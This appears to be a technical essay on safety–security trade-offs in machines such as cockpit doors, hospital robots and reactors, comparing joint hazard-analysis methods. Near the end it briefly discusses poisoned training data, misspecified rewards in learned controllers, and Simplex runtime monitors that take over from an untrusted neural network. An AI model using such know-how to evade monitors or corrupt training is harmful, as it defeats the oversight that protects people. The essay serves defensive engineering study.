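BEA attributed the crash to the co-pilot's deliberate act and found that medical certification had failed to stop a pilot with psychotic symptoms from flying. The cockpit door protected the people on board from intruders, but it also stopped anyone from reaching him. According to BEA, the authorities had not fully considered the threat from a pilot already inside.

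BEA considered other designs for the cockpit door, such as a fingerprint reader or a key that a pilot takes when leaving the cockpit. It concluded that they would weaken security or add cost with little or no security benefit. Because it considered attacks by intruders the greater threat, it did not recommend changing the door.

### Two people in the cockpit

The rules for using the door did change. Three days after the crash, EASA, the European aviation safety agency, recommended that airlines keep two authorised people in the cockpit at all times or take equivalent measures. A flight attendant could stand in for an absent pilot and open the door in an emergency. BEA thought this would make it harder for a pilot to crash deliberately, though pilots had done so before with another pilot beside them. But it warned that the extra person could introduce new security risks.

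Many people in the industry shared that concern. EASA's *Summary of survey results on Assessment of effectiveness of 2-persons-in-the-cockpit recommendation* (2016) analyses 268 replies, which the agency selected so that individual pilots would not dominate. Of these, 165 did not consider the advice effective and appropriate, while 81 did. Harm to security was the most common answer among everyone who reported new risks. EASA cautioned that the survey might not represent the industry. In July 2016, the agency left the decision to each airline's risk assessment, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

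AirlineGeeks' *A321 Flew 10 Minutes With No Pilot Supervision* (2025) reports that Lufthansa had required a second person in the cockpit but later changed that procedure. On 17 February 2024, the co-pilot of a Lufthansa Airbus carrying 205 people suddenly became incapacitated while alone in the cockpit. Fox News' *Lufthansa flight flew 10 minutes without conscious pilot, investigation reveals* reports that the captain returned after eight minutes and could not get in with the normal procedure. Someone entered the emergency code, and the co-pilot opened the door himself just before it would have unlocked. The flight diverted to Madrid.

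In this case the emergency code was about to work, but for eight minutes nobody had known that it was needed. A second person in the cockpit could have called for help immediately.

EASA changed its advice again on 18 May 2026. Its *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) recommends, but does not require, keeping two people in the cockpit at all times. The agency cites experience in the United States, China and Japan, and at European airlines with such a policy, and finds that the policy has not created safety risks greater than the risk of a pilot being locked out. Airlines that follow it have to train attendants to stand in for a pilot and have one fewer attendant in the cabin during each break. An airline can do without the second person if it documents a risk assessment showing that its alternative is equally safe.

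### When a nurse has no password

A login on an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a vein, protects the patient from a stranger who might change the dose, but it puts the patient at risk if a nurse from another ward has to intervene quickly and has no account. Kolb and colleagues note the same problem with passwords that protect medical data.

Requiring a login on an infusion pump can help keep out attackers, but it can also delay treatment in an emergency. Hospitals can address this conflict with emergency access, which lets someone use the pump without the normal login and records what they do. However, a stranger at the bedside can use it too, and the record only helps afterwards. Limiting emergency access to the pump's own buttons would at least prevent attackers on the network from using it. The pump could also allow emergency users to stop or slow the drug but not to increase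 the dose. Even stopping can be dangerous if the drug is maintaining the patient's blood pressure, so clinicians need to decide which actions to allow for each drug.

Someone also has to review the emergency access records. If ward staff use emergency access 30 times a day because the normal login is slow, a single misuse is hard to find among about 900 entries a month. A faster login, such as tapping a staff badge, would help both the nurses and the person checking the records for intruders.

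### Stopping a machine by blocking its signal

Many remotely supervised machines stop when they lose contact with the operator. This protects bystanders from a machine that nobody is watching, but it also lets anyone who can block the signal stop the machine, even if the signal is encrypted.

Attackers can also forge a stop command if the machine doesn't check who sent it. According to news reports, in August 2023 someone halted about 20 trains in Poland by transmitting false emergency-stop signals, without injuring anyone. Checking the sender would prevent this, but the machine might then reject a genuine stop command because a key had expired. A stop button wired directly to the motors avoids that problem for people standing next to the machine.

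Waiting longer before stopping reduces accidental stops but doesn't prevent deliberate ones. Suppose the hospital robot expects ten messages a second from the desk, and the network randomly loses 1% of them. If the robot stopped after one missing message, it would stop about 360 times an hour. If it waited for three missing messages in a row, it would stop about once every 28 hours (36,000 × 0.01³ = 0.036 times an hour). During that 0.3-second wait, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel 45 centimetres before starting to brake. A jammer that blocks every message would still stop the robot after the same wait.

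Stopping a robot immediately is not always safe, so designers can define graded safe states that depend on where the robot is and what it is doing.

| Situation when contact is lost | Danger of stopping at once | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot in an empty corridor | Medicine arrives late | Stop |
| Delivery robot in a lift doorway | Patients and staff cannot use the lift | Move clear slowly, then stop |
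| Driverless car on a railway crossing | A train hits the car | Clear the tracks, then pull over |
| Robot lifting a patient | The patient is left hanging, or falls if the motors lose power | Hold the patient, then lower them slowly onto the bed |

The drawbacks are that the machine keeps moving for a few seconds without supervision and that engineers have to test each response separately. An attacker who can falsify the car's position might make it behave as if it were on a crossing, so that it keeps moving when it should stop. A low speed limit, a short maximum distance and a scanner that stays active would reduce the danger.

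### Updating software that has passed its safety tests

Safety and security requirements can conflict when a device needs a security update. The update fixes a known flaw that an intruder could exploit, but changing the software may invalidate some of its earlier safety test results. Engineers can retest everything, but the machines stay vulnerable until they finish. If they skip the tests, the update might introduce a fault, such as one that slows the brakes. Learned models are even harder to update because correcting one response may change others that nobody thought to retest.

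Some fixes avoid the conflict because they don't change the machine. Unitree and SharkNinja both fixed serious flaws in their cloud services without changing the software on their robots. Keeping the safety function separate from network-connected software also helps. The hospital robot's manufacturer could then update its Wi-Fi software without changing the scanner or the circuit that stops the motors. Engineers would still have to check that the two parts work together.

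When the robot's own software has to change, the manufacturer can install the update on a few machines first and watch for problems. This finds common faults but can easily miss rare ones. Suppose an update causes a dangerous fault once per 1,000 days of robot operation. Ten robots running for a week would have about a 7% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.999⁷⁰). For a 95% chance, the manufacturer would need about 3,000 robot-days, such as 100 robots running for a month. Meanwhile, the rest of the fleet would still have the security flaw, and attackers could find it by comparing the old and new software.

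In *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, Menon and Vidalis recommend resolving such conflicts through defence in depth. This principle, which both fields share, is to use several layers of protection so that safety doesn't depend on any one of them. For example, the hospital could block the vulnerable connection at its firewall while the manufacturer tests the update. But if the block also cut off the red stop button, someone would have to accompany the robot, or the hospital would have to take it out of service.

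Whatever the law requires about updates, the team also needs a way to restore the old software version if the new one fails. But an attacker who can trigger that process could bring back the flaw that the update fixed. The robot should therefore accept an older version only with fresh approval from the manufacturer, although waiting for that approval could delay a genuine repair.

### Security checks in a fast control loop

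Encrypting a command and checking its sender protect the patient from movements caused by forged commands, but both steps take time. If the delay is too long, the arm may respond late or act on an old command.

Suppose a surgical robot's controller runs 1,000 times a second, leaving one millisecond for each cycle. If encrypting a message and checking it take 0.05 milliseconds each, doing both for one command and one reply takes 0.2 milliseconds, a fifth of the cycle. The hospital robot would travel only 0.3 millimetres in that time, compared with 30 centimetres while its brakes engage, so the delay doesn't justify leaving its commands unprotected.

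A security check that takes a fraction of a millisecond would add little to a network delay such as the 100 milliseconds in one of Bonaci and colleagues' surgical tests. The added delay matters more inside the arm's own controller, where a dangerous jump can happen within a few milliseconds.

A security check that is fast on average can still miss a deadline when the processor is busy, so engineers need to measure the slowest case on the actual machine. They can save time by doing the slow identity check once, when the surgeon connects, and using a faster check for each command. They can also leave a command unencrypted if it doesn't need to be secret, as long as the robot verifies the sender. An eavesdropper could then follow the robot's movements but not forge commands. A separate security chip would take work off the main processor, but it would add another part that can fail.

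Engineers must also decide what the robot should do when a message fails the check. Ignoring the message protects the patient from a forged command, but if many messages in a row fail, the robot has in effect lost contact with the surgeon and must enter a safe state.

### Recording the decision

A team should record each of these choices in one place that its safety and security engineers both use. An EU-funded project run by EASA proposes an integrated hazard log for this purpose, along with shared terminology. The project found that organisations use risk terms and rating scales differently. A "medium" risk in a security report may therefore not be comparable with one in a safety report.

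A formal model can help the team compare the options. *Safety and Security Interactions Modeling Using the BDMP Formalism* describes one that ranks safety risks from both accidents and attacks. The team still has to record which assumptions the ranking depends on. For the hospital robot, the record might look like this.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision | If the robot loses contact with the desk for 0.3 seconds, it stops, except in a lift doorway, where it first moves clear at walking pace or slower |
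| Who is protected from what | Stopping protects patients from an unsupervised robot; moving clear protects people who need the lift |
| Rejected option | Stopping everywhere, because a jammer could use the robot to block the lift |
| Assumption | The scanner still stops the motors when the network is down |
| Remaining risk | Someone with a jammer can delay medicines, so staff carry urgent ones by hand |
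| Accepted by | The hospital's safety manager and head of pharmacy, by name and date |
| Reasons to reconsider | Two unexplained stops in a week, a change to the scanner, or a similar attack elsewhere |

The cockpit door shows why the record should include assumptions and reasons to reconsider them. The authorities who required the door assumed the threat would come from outside. In November 2013, 16 months before the Germanwings crash, an airliner crashed in Namibia after its captain was left alone in the cockpit. The autopilot had been commanded to descend to the ground, and the recorder captured repeated knocking and calls from people trying to get in. That crash was a reason to re-examine the assumption immediately, although the final investigation report was not published until March 2016.

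An attacker can also use such a record to find the machine's weaknesses. The team can restrict access to the technical details of a vulnerability, but the operator still needs to know about the remaining risk and what to do if the robot stops.

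## How can safety and security be analysed together?

The hospital team can record a decision about jammers only if someone has thought of them. In a joint analysis, engineers use one procedure to look for both accidental and deliberate causes of the same hazards. They have mostly built joint methods by extending three older safety tools: the failure table, the fault tree and the analysis of unsafe commands.

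### Adding threats to a failure table

In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each part of a machine can fail, along with the causes and effects, and rate how serious each effect is. Failure Mode, Vulnerabilities and Effects Analysis (FMVEA) adds the ways someone could exploit each part. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (Yu, Wagner and Luo, 2020) describes FMVEA as a way to identify chains of cause and effect that begin with a vulnerability.

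For the hospital robot's laser scanner, one entry might be "reports a clear floor when a patient is there". The engineers would list a dirty lens as an accidental cause and an intruder who has shortened the stopping distance as a deliberate one. They would need to rate the shared effect only once.

SAHARA, short for Security-Aware Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment, combines the car industry's procedure for rating hazards with STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist of threats. STRIDE covers six types of threat: pretending to be someone else, tampering, denying having taken an action, disclosing information, blocking a service and gaining extra privileges. Analysts look for these threats in the system and work out which could affect safety. On the robot's network link, a forged "continue" command and a jammer both endanger patients. Someone who reads the delivery records threatens only privacy, so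 the hazard analysis can leave that threat out.

Many engineers already know how to fill in such tables, which is a practical advantage. But *An STPA-Based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (Yu, Wagner and Luo, 2020) classes both methods as component-based, because they start by dividing the machine into parts. The scanner and the red stop button would have separate entries, and neither entry would prompt the engineers to ask whether one intruder could disable both.

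### Faults and attacks in one tree

An attack-fault tree combines a fault tree with an attack tree. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, such as the robot hitting a patient, and branches down to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough. If the causes are independent and have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the AND gate multiplies them. The OR gate subtracts the chance that none of them occurs from one, which gives 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), where ∏ means the product over all the causes. An attack tree has the same structure, with an attacker's goal at the top and the steps of the attack at the bottom.

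*Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a drone crashes into a person. The possible causes are a damaged rotor (probability 0.7), a miscalculated path (0.2) and lost control messages (0.5), so the OR rule gives a crash probability of 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.88. These figures are for illustration. An attacker can also make the drone lose messages by flooding it with traffic. The attacker must find the components that receive the messages (0.1) and generate the traffic (0.8), so the AND rule gives a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.

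In the simplest version of Pekaric and colleagues' combined tree, the attack's probability of 0.08 replaces the 0.5 for lost messages, and the total falls to 0.78. The drone seems safer with an attacker because the analysts have left out accidental losses. If an OR gate combines both causes, the chance of losing messages is 1 − 0.5 × 0.92 = 0.54, and the total rises to 0.89. Their fuller tree does include a poor connection as a cause.

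The SAFT-GT software automates part of this work. A safety expert draws the fault tree by hand and marks the events that an attacker could also cause. The software inspects the running drone to identify its programs and their versions, looks up their known vulnerabilities in public databases and builds an attack tree for each vulnerable component. It attaches an attack to a marked event only if the vulnerability's effect matches that event. For example, a vulnerability must seriously affect availability to be linked to lost messages. The analysis runs again when the drone's software configuration changes.

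This keeps the tree current, but only for flaws that someone has catalogued. A manufacturer's own control program that requires no login may never appear in the databases. The household-robot flaws that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues kept out of the official catalogue would probably be missing too. The software treats a patched version as safe but does not model protections such as a firewall, which leave the version number unchanged.

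Fault trees and attack trees also calculate probability differently at an OR gate. Kolb and colleagues explain that an attack tree takes the highest probability among the options, whereas a fault tree calculates the probability that at least one occurs. If an intruder has 20 possible routes into a robot, each with a 10% chance of success, the attack-tree rule gives 10% and the fault-tree rule gives 88%. The 10% figure fits an attacker who chooses one route and gives up if it fails, while the 88% figure fits one who tries them all, provided that the routes succeed or fail independently.

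The calculations assume that all the causes at the bottom of the tree are independent. Suppose one break-in, with a probability of 1 in 1,000, lets an intruder start the wheels, disable the scanner and block the stop button. If the analyst draws the break-in three times, once under each branch of an AND gate, the calculation gives 1 in a billion. The correct answer is 1 in 1,000, which the analyst gets by drawing the break-in once and connecting it to all three branches. A common cause has to appear as a single event, so the analyst has to know about it before drawing the tree.

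### Starting from unsafe commands

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, has four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the hospital robot, one loss is an injured patient, and one hazard is that the robot moves when a person is within its stopping distance. Second, they draw a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. Third, they consider how each command could be unsafe: it might not be given, be given in the wrong situation or at the wrong time, last too long, or end too soon. Finally, they look for scenarios that could lead to each unsafe command and turn those scenarios into requirements.

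STPA-Sec, which Young and Leveson introduced as a security extension, follows the same steps but looks for vulnerabilities and deliberate causes. It aims to remove weaknesses rather than list every attacker. Yu and colleagues compare this to strengthening a castle's walls regardless of who the enemy is, but the comparison is limited because thicker walls don't prevent tunnelling.

Friedberg and colleagues combined the two methods in STPA-SafeSec (2017). They added security requirements unrelated to safety and linked the boxes in the control diagram to real components. These links could expose a common cause of failure. For example, the diagram may show the scanner's stop and the operator's stop as separate boxes even though both depend on the same computer.

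The control diagram includes the operator, so the analysis also covers a person who gives the wrong command for an understandable reason. Yu and colleagues analysed a system that locks and unlocks a car with a smartphone. An attacker could alter the phone's display to lead the owner to give the wrong command, or the system could show the wrong state for the doors. In either case, the system receives a genuine command from the owner.

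The table applies STPA-Sec to one of the hospital robot's commands, "continue moving". Either the robot's planner or the operator at the desk can give this command.

| How "continue moving" becomes unsafe | Fault | Attack | Interface cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed: the robot blocks a fire exit | The planner crashes | A jammer blocks the command | The "exit blocked" alarm sounds like "drawer left open", so the operator ignores it |
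| Given in the wrong situation: a patient is in the way | Glare hides the patient from the camera | An intruder forges the command | A frozen picture shows the operator an empty corridor |
| Given at the wrong time: a patient has stepped out since the operator looked | A busy network delays the command | An intruder holds the command back and releases it later | The button gives no sign that the first press worked, so the operator presses it again |
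| Lasts too long: the robot drives past the point where it should stop | The motor controller keeps repeating the last speed | An intruder blocks the message that ends the movement | The operator presses "pause" without knowing that it takes effect only at the next junction |

An analysis that treated standing still as safe could easily miss the blocked fire exit. A command that ends too soon can cause a similar problem, for example by leaving the robot halfway out of a lift.

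Some requirements deal with several causes at once. If the robot rejects any "continue" command more than half a second old, it is protected from both a busy network and an intruder who delays messages. The rule doesn't help when a command arrives on time but the operator was looking at a frozen picture. To cover that case, the desk could attach the time of the latest camera picture to each command, and the robot could reject commands based on an old picture. An intruder who replayed a recording with false times would still defeat this check unless the robot also signed its pictures.

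### What one break-in does to the calculation

STPA-Sec doesn't show how likely these scenarios are. Suppose, with invented figures, that the robot receives a dangerous command 0.1 times a year, the scanner's stop fails once in 1,000 demands, and the operator's stop fails once in 10. If the failures are independent, the robot hits someone 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.00001 times a year, or 10 times per million robot-years.

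Even without an attacker, the failures may not be independent. If a fifth of the dangerous commands occur during a network outage, when the red button doesn't work, the operator's stop fails 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28% of the time. The expected number of collisions then rises from 10 to 28 per million robot-years.

Now suppose that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a break-in, and that the intruder sends the dangerous command and disables both stops. The robot then hits someone 10⁻³ times a year through this path alone, a hundred times the original figure. Making the scanner or the operator more reliable would not reduce this rate.

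If the scanner cuts power to the motors directly and the intruder can't alter its settings, the intruder can make the robot hit someone only when the scanner also happens to fail. The chance of a collision caused by a break-in then falls to 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ a year. The next table shows how the results change with the chance of a break-in. Accidents add 10 collisions to every figure.

| Yearly chance of a break-in | Collisions per million robot-years: scanner within the intruder's reach | Collisions per million robot-years: scanner beyond reach |
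|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.01 |

The table is a poor forecast because nobody can measure the break-in rate well enough to say which row applies. But putting the scanner out of reach reduces collisions by a factor of 1,000 in every row, so the manufacturer can choose the safer design without knowing the rate.

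The last column still understates the risk, because the intruder has time to send the robot at people repeatedly. If the scanner's failures are independent, 100 attempts have a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5% chance of including at least one failure. In the 1 in 1,000 row, that raises the result from 1 collision to about 95. The intruder could also make the robot go faster. At 3 metres per second, twice its normal speed, the robot would need about 1.36 metres to stop on a dry floor, but the scanner reacts only at 70 centimetres, so the speed limit must also be protected from the intruder.

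### The same problem in a chemical reactor

Chemical engineers use a similar calculation called layer of protection analysis, or LOPA. They multiply the frequency of a triggering event by the probability that each layer of protection fails, then compare the result with a target. *Cyber LOPA* adds attacks to this calculation and applies it to a simulated reactor with an industrial control system at Qatar University. The hazard is an overflow that could kill two or more people, and the target is no more than one such overflow in a million years.

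A control system manages the liquid level in the reactor, and a separate safety system is meant to close the inlet if the level gets too high. But the two exchange data, so an intruder can attack the safety system directly or reach it by first taking over the control system. The hospital robot would have the same weakness if its scanner sent maintenance data to the main computer over a connection that also accepted new settings.

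If the calculation ignores attacks, the safety system may fail at most once in 113 demands. If it includes attacks on the control system but assumes that nobody can hack the safety system, the limit tightens only slightly, to once in 117. The chosen design allows a 0.3% chance of a successful direct attack on the safety system and a 4.26% chance that an intruder in the control system can cross the link to the safety system. With those risks included, the limit is once in 500 demands, so the safety system has to be more than four times as reliable as it would if attacks were ignored.

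More reliable parts can't always make up for weak security. The paper's equations imply that even a safety system whose parts never break would miss the target if a direct attack had more than about a 0.67% chance of succeeding.

### Can anyone measure the chance of an attack?

The reactor's attack figures came from the research team's experience of trying to break into the equipment and from a public vulnerability database. *Cyber LOPA* acknowledges that there are no agreed data for attacks as there are for broken parts. When the attack probabilities are small, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of a direct attack changes the required reliability by about 15%. The same error changes it by about 80% near the point where the design becomes impossible.

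Estimating how often successful attacks will happen requires knowing how often someone tries and how often an attempt succeeds. Researchers can measure the success rate in a laboratory, as they did in the *ANNIE* study, but not how many people will try to attack a hospital robot next year. *Cyber LOPA* suggests estimating attempts by insiders from the number of employees with access and their working hours. That seems too crude, because most employees will never attack anything, while one resentful technician may try every night. According to the paper, attempts by outsiders can't be estimated accurately.

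SAFT-GT uses the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that someone, somewhere, will exploit a published vulnerability within a year. The score has the advantage of using evidence about real attackers. But a flaw that criminals exploit in thousands of office computers may not interest them in a drone, and the statistics won't capture a person with a grudge against one hospital. Pekaric and colleagues focus on how the result changes over time, not on its absolute value. If a newly published flaw doubles the figure overnight, the operator has a reason to act even if both numbers are wrong.

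They also leave out profiles of specific attackers, partly because an inaccurate profile can create a false sense of security. Other attack-fault trees include profiles of the attacker's skills and resources. According to Kolb and colleagues, analysts can then calculate how likely an attack is for a given budget. This helps them compare protections, since a measure that raises the cost of an attack from $50 to $50,000 is valuable even if nobody knows how many attackers there are.

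Another approach is to give faults probabilities and rate attacks only as low, medium or high. This avoids false precision, but a rating of "medium" can't be multiplied by a probability of 1 in 1,000. Analysts can still look for combinations of causes made up entirely of attack steps. These combinations deserve attention first because an intruder could complete them without waiting for a part to fail.

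Numerical estimates for attacks are therefore more useful for comparing two designs than for proving that one is safe enough. The scanner calculation supports a choice of wiring, but not a claim that the robot will hit fewer than 20 people per million robot-years.

### How the methods compare in practice

Researchers have compared some of these methods on the same kind of system. Two of the comparisons in the table involve CHASSIS, in which engineers draw diagrams of how people use a system and how others might misuse it. Yu and colleagues summarise the results of both comparisons. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) presents DeepSTPA, which extends STPA to learned models.

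| Methods | Who applied them, and to what | What they found | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMVEA and CHASSIS | Schmittner and colleagues, to car electronics | CHASSIS suits early design; FMVEA suits later stages, when more details are known | CHASSIS relies heavily on experts; FMVEA needs a detailed model of the system |
| STPA-Sec and CHASSIS | Wei and Madnick, to software updates for cars | STPA-Sec identified more hazards; CHASSIS was better for following information through the system | Not given in the summaries |
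| STPA-Sec and a version based on data flows | Yu and colleagues, to the smartphone car key | The data-flow version covered every scenario from STPA-Sec and added others, such as an attacker using up the computer's processing capacity | No times given |
| STPA and DeepSTPA | Qi and colleagues, to automatic emergency braking | DeepSTPA identified more hazards and causes, including mistakes in training | Low for STPA, high for DeepSTPA |

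These results are weaker than they look. In three of the four comparisons, an inventor of one of the methods made the comparison. The same analysts carried out both studies of the car key, so what they learned from one could have influenced the other. Qi and colleagues compared STPA results from an earlier study of a basic braking system with their own DeepSTPA results for a system with a learned model. They rated effort only as "low" or "high". A better test would be to give several independent teams a machine with known problems and count how many each team missed.

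In the car-key study, the data-flow version shows where in the system something can go wrong, while STPA-Sec shows in which situation it matters. An engineer fixing the Wi-Fi software needs to know the location, and a hospital manager writing the rules for lifts needs to know the situation. Schmittner and colleagues reported that STPA-Sec leaves out data exchanges with no direct connection to control, so an analyst using it might overlook a leak of the hospital's delivery records.

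The tree methods have had even less testing. Kolb and colleagues surveyed 14 joint methods and found no large case studies of them, although many exist for safety and security separately. One of the most substantial examples, an analysis of an oil pipeline, used attack-fault trees with up to 24 gates. A hospital robot with cameras, lifts, a cloud service and several operators could easily need more gates.

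*Model-driven Engineering of Safety and Security Systems* (Mashkoor, Egyed and Wille, 2020) reviewed 95 publications from 1992 to 2018 and found no method that clearly stood out. Seven of the studies used STPA or a related method. Of the 95, 33 concentrated on requirements and 28 on design, but only three on testing, so researchers have put far more work into finding possible problems on paper than into checking finished machines for them.

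### Hazards that begin in training

A learned model makes all these methods harder to apply. In Pekaric and colleagues' drone example, all path-planning mistakes are grouped under a single event, "miscalculation". That may be enough for a short program, but a neural network can misjudge a scene in too many ways to list, and its errors tend to occur together. If two robots run the same model, both may misjudge an unfamiliar type of wheelchair.

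Qi and colleagues reviewed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned models. Only five covered security as well as safety. All but two analysed only the finished system in operation, although a bad decision may come from the training data or from how the developers trained the model.

DeepSTPA adds the developers and their work to the control diagram. It treats preparing the data and training, evaluating and releasing the model as steps that someone controls, and analysts look for unsafe actions in each. Its example is an emergency brake that learns by trial and error in a simulator, where a reward function gives it points for good results. If the developers forget to include a secondary goal in the reward, the brake may learn to do something dangerous. An STPA diagram that begins with the car on the road would not include this mistake.

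DeepSTPA also follows information through the layers of the neural network. For example, if a layer condenses the camera image too much, the brake may lose details it needs. This layer-by-layer analysis seems less useful, because engineers usually can't tell which layer caused a particular error. It also contributes to the extra time and complexity.

The hospital robot's developers might reward it for fast deliveries without penalising it for passing too close to people. An attacker could achieve the same result by tampering with the training examples, as in the *MuTRAP* experiments. Qi and colleagues' example focuses on developers' errors, but analysts could add deliberate causes to the same diagram, as STPA-Sec does for a machine in operation.

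*ANNIE* (2025) combined safety and security analysis more directly, by searching for attacks that make a robot break safety rules. This tests the model itself, so nobody has to guess how it might fail. But it finds only the kinds of attack that the researchers try, and it doesn't cover the operator's screen or the stop button. A team could use such tests to check scenarios from STPA-Sec.

### One analysis or two?

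Industry usually analyses safety and security separately, according to *Cyber LOPA*. Supporters of a unified analysis can point to the reactor, where the safety engineers would have set the wrong reliability target without figures from the security team. Separate teams can also miss a hazard that arises from the combination of their decisions. Suppose the hospital robot's security team gives the scanner's maintenance connection a low priority because it carries no patient data, while the safety team assumes that the scanner works independently of the main computer. Each decision is reasonable for the team that made it, but together they leave patients exposed to an intruder who can switch off the scanner.

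Some practical arguments favour keeping the safety and security analyses separate. Safety and security experts know different things, and Pekaric and colleagues argue that each group can draw its own trees more easily than either could draw a combined one. They consider building a large attack-fault tree by hand error-prone and infeasible. The security analysis may also need updating more often, because a newly published flaw can change it within hours, while a brake's failure rate may stay the same for years. Some security problems, such as stolen delivery records, do not belong in a hazard analysis at all.

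A merged analysis can hide the relation between safety and security. Kolb and colleagues note that when a tree treats attacks and faults as the same kind of event, existing software can still analyse it, but nobody can use the tree to study trade-offs between the two fields. But they also say that it may not matter whether a fault or an attack caused the disruption. The cause makes no difference to a patient in front of the robot, but it matters to an engineer who has to choose between a better brake and a better login.

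Integrated analysis and coordinated separate analyses can be similar in practice. *Cyber LOPA* describes its procedure as integrated, but it keeps safety and security work separate and specifies what each passes to the other. The safety engineers first identify the hazards and the computers involved. The security engineers then estimate how likely an attacker is to succeed against the control system. The safety engineers use that estimate to design the safety system, and the security engineers analyse the design. If the new figures no longer meet the target, the two teams repeat the process. In the paper's worked example, the first design had a reliability factor of 600, but the security analysis raised the requirement to about 650, so the engineers had to improve the design.

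None of the four comparisons tests a unified team against two separate ones, so the choice rests more on argument than evidence. For the hospital robot, two analyses are probably enough if both teams use the same list of hazards and the same control diagram. In particular, the teams should work together to check whether a single event can defeat several protections that the safety calculation treats as independent. They need to repeat this check whenever someone connects two parts that used to be separate, even if the new cable only carries maintenance data.

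## Which protections still work when the AI, the network or the operator fails?

The hospital robot's red stop button stops working when the network fails, which may be when the operator needs it. The table lists five kinds of protection by how much of the machine must be working for them to help, from least to most.

| Protection | What must still work | Failures it covers | What defeats it | Cost in usefulness |
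|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limit on speed, force or reach | Mechanical parts | Wrong or hijacked AI, dead network, absent operator | A ramp, an overloaded cabinet, a sharp tool | Slower trips, lighter loads |
| Hard-wired stop | A switch, its wiring and the brakes | The same, once something triggers the stop | Nobody within reach, a worn switch | Interrupted work, regular testing |
| Simple backup controller | One trustworthy sensor, a small computer and the brakes | Bad, late or missing commands from the AI | A false sensor reading, a floor more slippery than assumed | Slowing down early near obstacles |
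| Authenticated commands, signed updates, separate networks | Secret keys and the computers that check them | Forged commands and altered software | A stolen key, a hijacked operator's desk | Managing keys, visits by technicians |
| Software check on the AI's plan | A second program's judgement and an accurate description of the room | Harmful plans, including slow and gentle ones | A kind of harm the checker doesn't recognise | False alarms and delay |

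The protections at the top rely on the fewest other things working, but they also take the least account of what the device is doing. For example, a speed limit doesn't prevent a robot from delivering the wrong drug at a safe speed.

### Limits that no command can change

A limit is physical only if it doesn't depend on a number stored in a computer. If the manufacturer gears the hospital robot's motors so that the wheels can't turn faster than walking pace, neither a model error nor an intruder can make it go faster on level ground. A limit in the motor controller's settings protects against model errors just as well, but an intruder who gains access to the settings can raise it. On a robot arm, metal end stops can keep a joint from swinging over a bed, and a clutch can slip above a set force.

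These limits apply even when there is no danger. At 1.5 metres per second, a 200-metre trip takes 2 minutes 13 seconds. Gearing the robot down to half that speed doubles the time, even at night in an empty corridor.

A hard-wired stop is a switch in the circuit that powers the motors. Pressing it breaks the circuit, and springs close the brakes, which need power to stay open. Because no software is involved, the stop works even if the robot's computer has crashed or an intruder controls it. But somebody has to press the switch, and if a nurse takes two seconds to reach it, the robot travels three metres at its normal speed. A pressure-sensitive bumper in the same circuit works without anyone pressing a switch, but only once the robot has touched someone. Staff also have to test the switch, since a broken one looks the same as a working one. Cutting power to some machines, such as a robot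 lifting a patient, is itself dangerous.

### A simple controller that takes over

Engineers can use a learned controller they don't trust by backing it up with a simpler one. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes this design, which is called Simplex or runtime assurance. A monitor switches between a high-performance controller, such as a neural network, and a safe controller that may do little more than brake. The F-16 fighter's ground-avoidance system uses a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre as its backup, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

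The learned controller may stay in charge only while the safe controller could still prevent harm. The monitor checks at intervals, so this must also be true of every state the machine could reach before the next check. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) applies this rule to vehicles by calculating all the positions they could reach. If any of these positions overlaps an obstacle, the safe controller takes over.

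For a wheeled robot that can simply brake, the monitor needs only the stopping distance from the wet-floor example, written here with the deceleration a instead of friction:

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

As before, v is the speed and t is the time before the brakes act. The robot then takes v/a seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, which gives the second term. The next table uses t = 0.1 seconds and two assumed decelerations.

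| Speed | Stopping distance at 2 m/s² | Stopping distance at 1 m/s² (slippery floor) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.35 m | 0.60 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.71 m | 1.28 m |
| 3 m/s | 2.55 m | 4.80 m |

These distances assume a stationary obstacle, such as a wall. At 1.5 m/s on the better floor, the robot takes 0.85 seconds to stop, and a person walking towards it at the same speed covers another 1.28 metres in that time. The monitor therefore has to switch when the person is about 2 metres from the robot, instead of 0.71 metres.

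Solving the formula for the highest safe speed gives v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at. With the figures from the wet-floor example (d = 0.7 metres, t = 0.2 seconds and a of about 1.47 m/s²), that speed is 1.17 m/s, so the hospital robot could work safely on newly mopped floors if it went 22% slower than usual.

### Testing the backup on a rover and a pendulum

Nesti and colleagues tested Simplex on a small wheeled rover with a top speed of about 3 m/s. As the rover approached an obstacle, its monitor limited the speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped it. They set the distance for each step by experiment because the wheels slipped on the corridor floor. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor issued a stop command within 100 milliseconds.

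Nesti and colleagues also simulated an attack that doubled the neural network's speed commands. The rover weaved and came close to the walls, but the monitor slowed it each time and it finished the course without a safety stop. They concede that this may not count as a proper cyberattack, and their demonstrations did not measure a success rate.

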